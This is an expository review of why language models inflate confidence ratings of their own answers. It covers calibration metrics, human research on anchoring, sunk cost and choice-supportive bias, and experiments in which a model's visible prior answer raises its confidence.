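# Sunk-cost and anchoring effects when a language model rates its own answer

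## What a self-rating is and when it counts as inflated

A self-rating is a score or probability that a language model gives to its own answer. People ask for one to decide whether to use the answer, check it, or take the question elsewhere. Suppose a user asks how many times the two hands of a clock overlap between noon and midnight, counting noon but not midnight. The model answers 12, on the grounds that the minute hand passes the hour hand once an hour for twelve hours. When the user asks how likely that is to be right, the model gives 95%. The right answer is 11, because the hour hand also moves, so the overlaps come about 65 minutes apart.

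This case alone does not show that anything went wrong with the rating. A model is well calibrated when its ratings match its accuracy, so out of twenty answers that it rates at 95%, one should be wrong. Ratings are inflated when more answers are wrong than the ratings imply. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models financial questions to answer from a folder of documents and collected a rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, with a mean of 98.5, but got only 82.9% of them right. By that count, 21 answers were wrong despite ratings like the one in the clock example. The true number is probably lower, because Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers over their format, such as a date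 written out in words. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated in the same test. It got 94.8% of the answers that it rated at 90 or above right, and its mean rating for them was 94.5.

### What the rating depends on

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes the probabilities for the next token from all the text before it. A rating is just a few more tokens in that sequence. It usually comes last. The prompts in *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test made of expert-level questions, ask for reasoning, an answer and a percentage in a single reply. The model then draws its rating from

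P(rating | question, chain, answer)

where "chain" is the reasoning chain, the text a model writes, visible or hidden, before it states its answer. If someone copies only the question and the answer into a new conversation and asks for the rating there, the model draws it from

P(rating | question, answer).

The same model rates the same answer in both cases. The ratings can still differ because the second case lacks the chain, and the wording around the answer has probably changed too.

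That second cause can have a large effect. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it, across five open models and four sets of questions. The models gave the answer's tokens a mean probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which they had originally written the answers. Most of the effect on their comparisons came from the wording of the instruction. Measuring what a chain does to a rating therefore requires the same instruction with and without the chain.

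In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied how a reasoning chain affects confidence in models that read images as well as text. In one of their examples, a model answers "3 inches" when the correct answer is 2. The probability of "3" rises as the chain approaches that answer and ends higher than it was without reasoning. They call this implicit answer conditioning. By the time the model writes the answer, the chain effectively contains it already, so the answer is easy to predict whether or not it is right. Their evidence is strongest for the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Reasoning had mixed effects when they asked the models directly whether the answer was correct, so the mechanism does not apply to every kind of rating. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that particular phrases in the reasoning were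 associated with excessive confidence in the final answer.

Both expressions above describe what the model will write. The rating should equal a different quantity, the probability that the answer is correct given the same text. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this probability. Before any reasoning, the rating should equal P(correct | question), the model's success rate over all the chains it might write. Afterwards, it should equal P(correct | question, chain, answer), the chance that this particular answer is correct. For a single question, the second probability can be higher or lower than the first. But over a large set of questions, both must average to the share of answers that are correct. So if the average rating rises between the two points, at least one set of ratings is miscalibrated.

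### Ways of obtaining a rating

The simplest way to get a self-rating is to ask for a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and requested a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 for each. This works with any model, even if the developer doesn't release its internal probabilities, but the numbers can be coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models, reports that on one test OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a rounded figure every time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 18% of the time.

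A verbal scale replaces the number with a phrase. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used seven steps from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to equally spaced values from 0 to 1, so the experimenters chose the spacing. The ten-step scale in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids that by printing a range beside each phrase, such as 0.9 to 1.0 for "Almost certain". Ratings in either words or numbers count as stated confidence.

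Token-probability confidence does not require the model to state how confident it is. One version combines the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the geometric mean is about 0.85. Using the geometric mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Either figure measures how predictable the wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the content is to be true. For example, an answer with two common spellings may split its probability between them.

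In the other version, the model is asked whether the answer is correct, and the rating is the probability of "true", or of "yes", as the next token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced this method as P(True). Welch and colleagues divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For example, if "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the rating is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Like a stated percentage, the result is a judgment about correctness, but it is on a continuous scale.

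### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. It rates five of them at 0.9, and four of those are right. It rates the other five at 0.6, and two of those are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by rating and measures the distance between each bin's mean rating and its share of right answers. It then averages these distances, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here the distances are 0.1 and 0.2 and the two bins have the same number of answers, so ECE is 0.15. A perfect score is zero. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins.

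The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the rating and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a rating of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so lower is better. The mean over the ten answers is 0.225. A rater minimises its expected score only by giving the true probability that its answer is right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate that a model guessing at random on four-option questions, and rating every answer 25%, would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Five of their 15 models scored worse than that. The best score was 0.103 and the worst 0.367.

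AUROC measures discrimination, or how well the ratings rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher rating, with ties counted as half. Of the 24 pairs in the example, 12 are in the right order, 10 are tied and 2 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

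Each measure misses something, which shows when the same ten answers get different ratings:

| Ratings of the same ten answers | Mean rating minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Every rating raised by 0.1 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

AUROC is the same in the first two rows because it depends only on the order of the ratings. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a uniform rise doesn't change it, so AUROC alone can miss inflation entirely. In the last row, ECE is perfect even though the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE also has little to do with how good the answers are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that has zero calibration error because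 it is always wrong and always states 0%.

The first column of figures is the most useful here because it is the only one whose values can be positive or negative. Michael and colleagues call this measure overconfidence and report 9 points of it across their tests, where the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

Published calibration errors are not always comparable. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* uses a root-mean-square version, which squares the distances before averaging and so gives large ones more weight. After an update in September 2026, its three most accurate entries had errors of 39, 20 and 51 points. Calibration error also depends on how the model is asked for its rating. On one set of questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.11 for the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with P(True), and 0.41 with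 stated percentages. They had the model rate all four options of each question, so these figures are weak evidence about ratings of its preferred answer alone. They are still a good reason not to compare ratings obtained by different methods.

### When a higher rating is inflation

Overconfidence is a state: the ratings are above the accuracy. Inflation is a change, a rise in the self-rating that no rise in accuracy matches. Measuring it takes two conditions:

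inflation = rise in mean rating − rise in accuracy.

The simplest comparison keeps the answer fixed and varies only whether the model sees it again as its own. The answer's accuracy doesn't change, and seeing it again adds no evidence, because the model produced it from the same question it now has in front of it. The rating should therefore stay the same, and any rise is inflation. This rule holds strictly only when the rater has everything that went into the answer. If the rater sees only the question and the answer, learning that the model worked out the answer at length may provide evidence about its accuracy.

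A reasoning chain can justify a higher rating because it can contain real evidence, such as a calculation that checks out or a contradiction that rules out an option. Suppose a model answers 60% of a test correctly without reasoning, and its mean rating is 65%. With reasoning, it answers 75% correctly, and its mean rating is 90%. The rating rose by 25 points and accuracy by 15, so 10 points of the rise are inflation. If the mean rating had risen only to 80%, none of the rise would be inflation, although the model would still be 5 points overconfident, as it was without reasoning.

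A third comparison keeps the answers fixed and shows or hides the chain. Individual ratings can justifiably change a lot, since a visible arithmetic error should lower a rating and a sound proof should raise it. If the rater uses the chain well, its AUROC rises while its mean rating stays equal to the accuracy. If the mean rises and AUROC does not, the chain has made the rater more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

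An inflated rating can be closer to the model's actual accuracy. Kim and Kang found that token-probability confidence, measured after the question alone, was below accuracy in 18 of 20 settings, so a moderate increase would have brought it closer to accuracy. A measurement should therefore include the gap between rating and accuracy in both conditions, as well as the difference between the conditions.

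Difficulty also complicates the comparison. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and Michael and colleagues found the same in models. On the hardest version of a task about life expectancy, the models stated 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%, while on easy tests most were underconfident. If reasoning makes a test easier for a model, its overconfidence should shrink for that reason alone, which could hide any increase caused by the visible chain of reasoning.

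*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) comes close to applying this standard. It computes mean rating minus accuracy for the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, at four lengths of reasoning. The results are hard to rely on, partly because only 574 of 1,368 calls across the whole study gave a usable response. The paper also reports a gap above 0.25 at every length but an ECE as low as 0.015, and ECE can never be smaller than the gap when both come from the same answers. In one case, a syllogism whose correct answer was "no", the model answered "yes" with a confidence of 1.0, both after a short chain and with no chain. That rating is worse than the one in the clock example, but the chain did not inflate it, because it was already at the maximum without the chain.

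### Anchoring, sunk cost and choice-supportive bias

Psychologists have named several ways that earlier commitments distort later judgments, and three come up often in discussions of self-rating. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a value seen earlier, even when that value carries no information. The sunk-cost effect is becoming more attached to a course of action because one has already spent effort or money on it. Choice-supportive bias is judging an option more favourably because one has chosen it.

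The names of these effects come from experiments with people, and whether they fit models is an empirical question. Each could describe a model that overrates its answer: a figure earlier in the text may pull the rating towards it, the model may treat a long chain of reasoning as an investment, or it may favour the answer because it is its own. But a thousand tokens of reasoning may not be a cost to a model in any sense that matters for the sunk-cost effect. Welch and colleagues found that longer chains went with lower confidence on average. A simple sunk-cost effect would produce the opposite, but harder questions probably also draw longer chains, which alone could explain the pattern.

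## What experiments with people found

Psychologists found decades ago that people, like language models, tend to overrate their own answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, cite earlier studies in which people were right only about 75% of the time when they gave a probability of 90%, and about 80% of the time when they claimed to be certain. They suspected that this happens because people who already favour an answer think of the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it. If so, making people write down the contrary evidence should improve their ratings.

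### Reasons for and against an answer

Their first experiment used general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, participants chose an answer and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, then chose an answer and gave a probability.

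In the second experiment, participants answered 30 ordinary questions, then 30 more for which they wrote reasons after choosing an answer but before rating it. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and the third wrote one of each. The table shows the results for the ordinary questions, then for the questions with reasons.

| What participants wrote | When | Accuracy | Mean rating | Mean rating minus accuracy | Calibration score |
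|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options (68 people) | Before choosing | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 points | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason for the chosen answer (66 people) | After choosing | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against the chosen answer (55 people) | After choosing | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
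| One reason for and one against (68 people) | After choosing | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The calibration score is like ECE but averages squared distances. Its square root is roughly the typical distance, which fell from about 15 points to 7 in the first experiment.

The full list of reasons had the largest effect. It cut overconfidence by 6.3 points, of which 2.3 came from lower ratings and 4.0 from higher accuracy. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own, but it suggests that listing the reasons may have helped people choose answers as well as rate them more cautiously.

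Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing. Koriat and colleagues inferred that people already think of such a reason when they rate an answer, so asking for it adds little. The result also counts against practice and effort as explanations, because people in this group had worked through the ordinary questions first and had to write something, yet they didn't improve.

Writing a contradicting reason improved people's calibration score significantly. Their overconfidence also fell by 2.2 points, but that could be chance. People found the task hard, and the analysis leaves out 11 of the original 66 because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The improvement remained significant with them included. Writing one reason of each kind produced no significant improvement, which surprised the experimenters, who noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group often only qualified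 the supporting ones. But the calibration score improved by the same amount in both groups, falling by 0.006, so the experiment is weak evidence that a contradicting reason works better alone than beside a supporting one.

The two experiments also differed in whether people wrote their reasons before or after choosing. To test whether the order mattered, Koriat and colleagues had another 44 people write one reason for each option before choosing. Their calibration did not improve either. The first experiment therefore probably succeeded more because the list was thorough than because people wrote it before choosing.

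Koriat and colleagues propose that a person searches memory until an answer emerges, then reviews the evidence and rates how likely the answer is to be right. Bias could enter at either stage. The lists from the first experiment suggest how the review works. People's ratings correlated with how strong they thought the first reason for the chosen answer was (0.66) and how strong they thought the first reason against the rejected answer was (0.39), but showed almost no correlation with the strength of reasons on the other side (0.00 and −0.02).

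That seems to conflict with the finding that contrary reasons improve calibration. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to produce contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in all their answers, while people still use the supporting evidence to decide which answers to be more confident in. On this account, contrary reasons would improve calibration more than discrimination. The results are compatible with that, since their measure of discrimination rose from 0.009 to 0.018 in the first experiment, but the change was not significant. Their practical advice was that extra effort does little good unless it goes into finding contrary reasons, which a language model can also be asked to do.

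### Fixation on one option

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option Fixation*, cite studies from 1982 and 1992 that had difficulty replicating the benefit of listing reasons. They also explain overconfidence differently from Koriat, who holds that people consider both options but recruit evidence in a way that favours one. Sieck and colleagues propose that people barely consider the other option. A person senses which option is more familiar, provisionally takes it to be true, and searches memory for facts that would explain why. If the explanation is coherent, the person's confidence is high. They never try to build an explanation for the other option, though a decent one might exist.

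The accounts lead to different predictions about what should help. Drawing people's attention to the second option should be enough if they have overlooked it, but it may not remove a bias against it.

To test this, Sieck and colleagues gave 184 students 30 questions about personal finance. One asked which kind of car insurance covers damage to your own car in an accident that you caused. The right answer, collision insurance, appeared beside either a tempting wrong answer (liability) or a less tempting one (comprehensive). Some students rated their answers in the usual way. Others saw one option at a time, imagined that it was the only one, and gave a probability that it was true. These two numbers didn't have to add up to 100%, so the experimenters converted them:

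confidence in A = rating of A / (rating of A + rating of B).

A student who gave 80% to one option and 40% to the other would end up with 80/120, or 67%, for the first.

Rating the options separately lowered both confidence and overconfidence, with no significant change in accuracy. It also made confidence depend more on how tempting the wrong answer was. Replacing a tempting wrong answer with a weaker one raised confidence by 0.15 standard deviations in the usual format and by 0.67 when students chose an answer and then rated each option separately. This difference is better evidence than the fall in confidence alone that students neglect the second option in the usual format, because a general shift towards caution would not produce it.

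In a second experiment, with 141 students, one group also had to type an explanation of why each option was true before rating it. This group was the least overconfident, and some of its ratings fell below its accuracy. However, the experimenters, rather than the students, made the correction by combining the two ratings afterwards. Sieck and colleagues leave open whether people could learn to do this themselves.

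McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, had already worked out why neglecting an option should make people overconfident. Let c(X) be how likely X seems when considered alone, and c(Y) the same for the competing answer. McKenzie models the stated confidence in X as

c(X) / [c(X) + c(Y)]^w,

where w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the person takes Y into account. Suppose both answers seem 80% likely when considered alone. With w = 1, the stated confidence in X is 50%, as it should be when exactly one of them is true. With w = 0, it stays at 80%.

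Neglecting the alternative produces overconfidence on average, though not always, because the ignored answer can also be weaker than the person's rating implies. McKenzie ran the formula over 9,801 combinations of c(X) and c(Y). Mean confidence and expected accuracy were both 69.0% when the alternative got full weight, but confidence rose to 74.7% and accuracy fell to 63.0% when it got none. McKenzie also reanalysed an experiment on simulated medical diagnosis, where people who took the alternative into account were overconfident by 12.5 points and people who underweighted it were overconfident by 17.5.

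Some psychologists doubt that overconfidence reveals any bias in how people think. Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that the choice of questions and random error can together account for it. Experimenters may pick unusually tricky questions. Random error can also push ratings up when the scale starts at 50%, since a person who should say 50% can err only upwards. This is a good objection to inferring a bias from overconfidence alone. It is weaker against the results of Sieck and colleagues, because random error doesn't obviously explain why people gave lower ratings on the same questions when they judged each option separately.

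### When explaining raises or lowers a rating

If people become confident by building an explanation, then asking them for one should raise their confidence. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), concludes that it does. For example, in Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), people imagined either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. They thought a candidate more likely to win if they had imagined his victory, even though imagining it gave them no new information about the election.

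According to Koehler, the task makes people temporarily treat the possibility as true and see how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they frame the problem around it, look for information relevant to it, and interpret the evidence in light of it, so they give less consideration to the alternatives. In a later paper on explanation and reliability, Tešić and Hahn also describe the rise in confidence as a consistent finding.

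Explaining can also have the opposite effect. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the method of Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. The participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they wrote their explanations. People initially overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

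Carroll's participants judged whether an event would happen, while Rozenblit and Keil's judged how much they themselves knew. Rozenblit and Keil's task was also easier to fail. Almost anyone can tell a passable story about a candidate winning, and the story doesn't show what it leaves out. To explain a zipper, people have to say how each part connects to the next, and they discover that they can't. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people often mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts work, a mistake that becomes hard to sustain once they have to write down the steps.

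A reasoning chain that collects reasons for an answer is like imagining the election result, while one that must carry a calculation through to the end is more like explaining the zipper. These experiments don't support a general rule that explaining an answer inflates its rating.

### Sunk costs and responsibility for a decision

People may also stand by an answer because of what they have already put into it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of money already spent on season tickets to a university theatre. The first 60 people to ask for tickets were randomly assigned to pay the normal $15 or get $2 or $7 off. Arkes and Blumer left out six who had bought tickets as couples. Everyone then held the same tickets, so the price they had paid should not have affected how many they used. But over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used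 an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups.

The evidence comes from real behaviour with real money, but it is weak. The differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction, and they disappeared over the last five plays. A $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did, which is odd if people attend because of how much they spent.

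The sunk-cost effect was much larger in a questionnaire about an airline company developing a plane that radar cannot detect, just as a competitor starts selling a better one. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would pay for the last 10%. When an employee proposed spending $1 million to start such a project, only 10 of 60 agreed. The split was the same when the proposed sum was raised to $10 million to rule out the possibility that students had expected a cheap and inferior plane.

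Arkes and Blumer then asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41.0% when the scenario included the earlier spending and 34.0% when it did not. This is their closest result to an inflated self-rating, because the students estimated a probability instead of deciding what to do. Part of the difference may have been justified. A nearly finished project has fewer ways left to fail than one that has not started, and the scenario did not separate the money spent from the progress made.

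The experiment also did not establish whether higher estimates make people continue or wanting to continue raises their estimates. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told half their participants the exact probability that a project would succeed, which left little room for inflating it, and these people still showed the sunk-cost effect. So people can persist without inflating their estimates, and sticking with an answer doesn't by itself show that someone overrates it.

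Responsibility may matter as well as money. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play making investment decisions for a company. He varied whether they were personally responsible for an earlier decision and whether it had gone well or badly. According to Arkes and Blumer's summary, students who felt responsible for a failed decision put more money into the same option than students whose decision had succeeded. Staw called this escalating commitment. It suggests that people may be trying to justify themselves, since they would invest less after a failure if they were simply responding to results.

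Attempts to replicate the finding have had inconsistent results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and one from 2022 with mixed results. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Staw's experiment is therefore a weak basis for predicting what models do, and a model may also have nothing that corresponds to feeling responsible.

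### Anchors and earlier choices

An earlier number can affect people's judgment even when they have invested nothing in it and aren't responsible for it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 after the number 10 and 45 after 65, even though the participants had every reason to think the number was random and had no stake in it. Unlike the other effects described here, anchoring does not require the earlier value to be one's own.

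People's own choices can also bias their later estimates. Jazayeri and Movshon, in *A New Perceptual Illusion Reveals Mechanisms of Sensory Decoding* (2007), showed people a field of moving dots and asked whether the motion was clockwise or counter-clockwise of a reference mark. On about a third of the trials, people then also indicated the exact direction. Their estimates were too far from the mark, on the side they had just chosen.

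*Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* reports the same pattern with tilted lines, this time with an estimate on every trial. The bias was larger when the lines' tilts varied more and when their overall orientation was closer to the boundary. For orientations near the boundary, the estimates formed two clusters, one on each side, as though people had ruled out the half of the range they had just rejected. Some agreement between choice and estimate would arise anyway, because both depend on the same noisy impression, but that alone should produce a single cluster around the boundary.

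These experiments tested perception, and the choice shifted people's estimates of direction or tilt rather than their ratings of confidence. But they show that a choice can affect a later judgment within seconds, even when the person has invested nothing in it. A model that writes "12" and then rates "12" could similarly treat the answer as settled and judge everything else to fit it.

People's beliefs about what they chose can also bias their memory. In *Memory Attributions for Choices* (2007), Henkel and Mather had people choose between pairs of options that each had good and bad features. Later, they told the participants which option they had picked, sometimes falsely, and asked them which features belonged to which option. People credited more of the good features to the option they believed they had chosen, even when they had actually chosen the other one. This is relevant to a language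 model rating its own answer, because the model can read in its context that it gave a particular answer, whether or not it did.

Choosing does not always increase confidence, however. In their first experiment, Sieck and colleagues also compared students who had to pick an answer before rating their confidence with students who only gave probabilities for the two options. The students who had to pick were less overconfident, as in several earlier studies, whereas a simple choice-supportive bias would have produced the opposite result. Sieck and colleagues suggest that a second request prompts people to think again and consider the option they had neglected.

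### Why the effect of an answer is hard to isolate in people

To measure how an answer affects its own rating, researchers would compare ratings from the same person, with the same knowledge, with and without the answer in mind. No experiment on people can quite do this, because nobody can be made to forget an answer they have just given.

Asking for the rating before the answer does not ensure that people rate before they choose. Koriat and colleagues conceded that the 44 people who wrote their reasons first may already have chosen silently. The students who only gave probabilities in the experiment by Sieck and colleagues may also have had a favourite from the start. If so, the experiment compared announcing a choice with keeping it private, which might be why making the choice explicit did not raise confidence.

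Other designs change too much at once. A second person can rate the answer without having produced it, but that person knows different things and may be better or worse at the subject. Waiting a few weeks may weaken people's memory of their answer, but it also weakens their memory of the evidence for it. Misleading people about their choice, as Henkel and Mather did, isolates the effect better because it changes only what they believe they chose. But it works only when they have partly forgotten the original choice, and they still believe they made a choice, just a different one. With a language model, an experimenter can delete the answer from the text and ask the same model for the rating again.

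## Measuring how much a visible answer raises its own rating

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, ran this experiment with questions about the latitude of cities. In one question, the model had to choose between 16.8 and 25.3 as the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. After answering, the model could change its answer, with its first answer either visible in the conversation or blanked out.

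Other researchers kept the answer visible and varied either the timing of the rating or whether the answer appeared as the model's own message. Models generally rated an answer more favourably when it appeared to be their own. The findings conflict on which signs of authorship matter.

### Showing or hiding the answer

The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask a question with two options and have the model reply with a single letter in a fixed form, such as "My answer is:b".
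2. Record the probability of each letter at that point. The model never sees these figures.
3. Copy the question and the reply into a second prompt. In the shown version, leave the answer as it is. In the hidden version, replace the letter with "xx" and say so.
4. Add a message that invites the model to change its answer. The message also describes the advice of another model, which recommends the same option, recommends the other one, or has its answer replaced by "xx" as well.
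5. Record the new probability of the option that the model chose in step 1, even if it now chooses the other one.

The last step keeps accuracy constant. If the experimenter recorded confidence in the model's final answer, confidence might rise only because the model had switched to a better answer.

Kumaran and colleagues used a fictional advising model and made up its recommendation and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They combined two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracies to make 36 versions of each question. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in every version.

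Gemma's raw token probabilities were too extreme, so the experimenters divided its score for each letter by 3.3 before converting the scores to probabilities:

confidence in a = exp(s_a / 3.3) / [exp(s_a / 3.3) + exp(s_b / 3.3)],

where s_a and s_b are the raw scores. If one letter's score is 6.6 higher than the other's, its probability is 99.9% without the division and 88% with it. They chose 3.3 because it gave the lowest calibration error on 40,000 other latitude questions, of which Gemma got 75.6% right. Anyone repeating the experiment probably needs a similar step, because otherwise many first answers will start near 100% and have no room to rise.

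The effect is clearest in the trials without advice. Gemma's confidence in its first answer rose by an average of 21.0 percentage points when the answer was visible and 0.1 points when it was hidden. The paper reports these figures as overconfidence scores of 0.210 and 0.001. The score is the difference between the final confidence and what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the first confidence and the advice, so without advice it is just the average change in confidence. Seeing the answer again adds no evidence, so the whole rise is inflation. If Gemma's first confidence averaged about 76%, in line with its accuracy, the visible answer raised it to about 97%.

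Gemma also changed its answer less often when the answer was visible, in 13.1% of trials compared with 32.5% when it was hidden. These averages cover all three kinds of advice, but most of the difference comes from trials where the advice opposed Gemma's answer. In those, it switched 39.2% of the time when the answer was shown and 85.0% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never switched when the answer was shown, and the averages imply that it switched in roughly 12% of hidden trials. Some of those switches are due to chance, because the model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities, and an option with a 90% probability is still not chosen in one draw out of ten. Models also overreact to opposing advice, so the trials without advice are better for measuring the effect of the visible answer alone.

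The effect also appeared in three other models. The last three columns below give the change in confidence from the first answer to the second, without advice.

| Model | Drop in switching when shown (all advice) | Confidence, hidden | Confidence, shown | Shown minus hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | +0.1 | +21.0 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | −7.9 | +14.4 | 22.3 |
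| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | −15.4 | +13.6 | 29.0 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | – | – | – |

GPT-4o has the largest gap between the two versions, but more than half of it comes from a fall in confidence when the answer was hidden. Telling the model that the answer has been replaced and may be changed could itself cast doubt on the answer. Comparing only the two final ratings would put GPT-4o's inflation at 29 points, but its confidence rose less than 14 points from its initial level when the answer was visible. Recording the initial confidence is therefore useful, even though the model never sees it.

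OpenAI did not release the scores needed to compute confidence for o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, so we know only how often it switched answers. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, switched more often after advice that agreed with it than after advice that didn't, and the experimenters did not analyze its results further.

With Gemma 3 12B, the effect also appeared on factual questions with four options, where the visible answer raised the log-odds of the first choice by about 1.4. That would raise a confidence of 50% to about 80%. An equation fitted to those questions also predicted Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice maths problems. Kumaran and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and in the abstract of that version they also report that the effect extends from simple factual questions to reasoning tasks.

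The main weakness is that confidence is measured as the probability that the model writes the same letter again, and a letter is easier to predict when it already appears a few lines above. Some of the 21 points could therefore come from repetition rather than from a judgment that the answer is right.

### Copying, missing knowledge and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to narrow down the cause. They report all three as rates of switching, not as confidence.

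To test whether the model was merely copying the answer it was shown, the experimenters replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones. The task was to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, which the model could do without error. It switched in 8.8% of trials when the conversation showed its own correct answer, and in 74.5% when the conversation showed the wrong number. This rules out pure copying, because the model must have processed the question again to correct the wrong answers. But it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on a trivial task, in some cases perhaps because of misleading advice, so some copying remains possible. A planted answer might also have more influence on a hard question, where the model has less knowledge to counter it.

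They next considered whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training, since a visible answer is in the prompt but the model has to recall a real city's latitude. They invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained the evidence as well as the answer. The model got 76.0% of these questions right, about as many as with real cities. It switched in 17.2% of shown trials and 33.2% of hidden ones, a gap of 16.0 points compared with 19.4 in the original experiment. The paper is inconsistent about whether that reduction is real. The two effects are statistically indistinguishable according to the main text, but the new one is significantly smaller according to a figure caption. Either way, most of the effect remains, so the explanation accounts for little of it.

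The third experiment changed little besides the stated author. The second message now attributed the original answer to another model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model switched in 33.2% of trials when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that authorship matters, but the new message also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could make any answer look less reliable. A tighter control would have included the same statement about the model's own answer, or omitted the statement entirely.

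### The same answer in the model's turn or the user's

A chat labels each message as written by the user or by the assistant, which is the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these labels to change who appeared to have written an answer, without hiding the answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and one of the four options as the answer. In one version, the answer was in the assistant turn, as though the model had just given it. In the other, the question and answer were both in the user turn. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be right, and the researchers repeated this for every option.

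The prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer, although the paper describes position as the only difference. When the model states its confidence as a percentage, the assistant version asks how confident it is that "your answer" is correct, while the user version asks about "the answer". The assistant version also opens by telling the model to answer the question, while the user version opens by introducing a question and its answer. The results therefore combine the effect of position with any effect of wording that also suggests whose answer it is.

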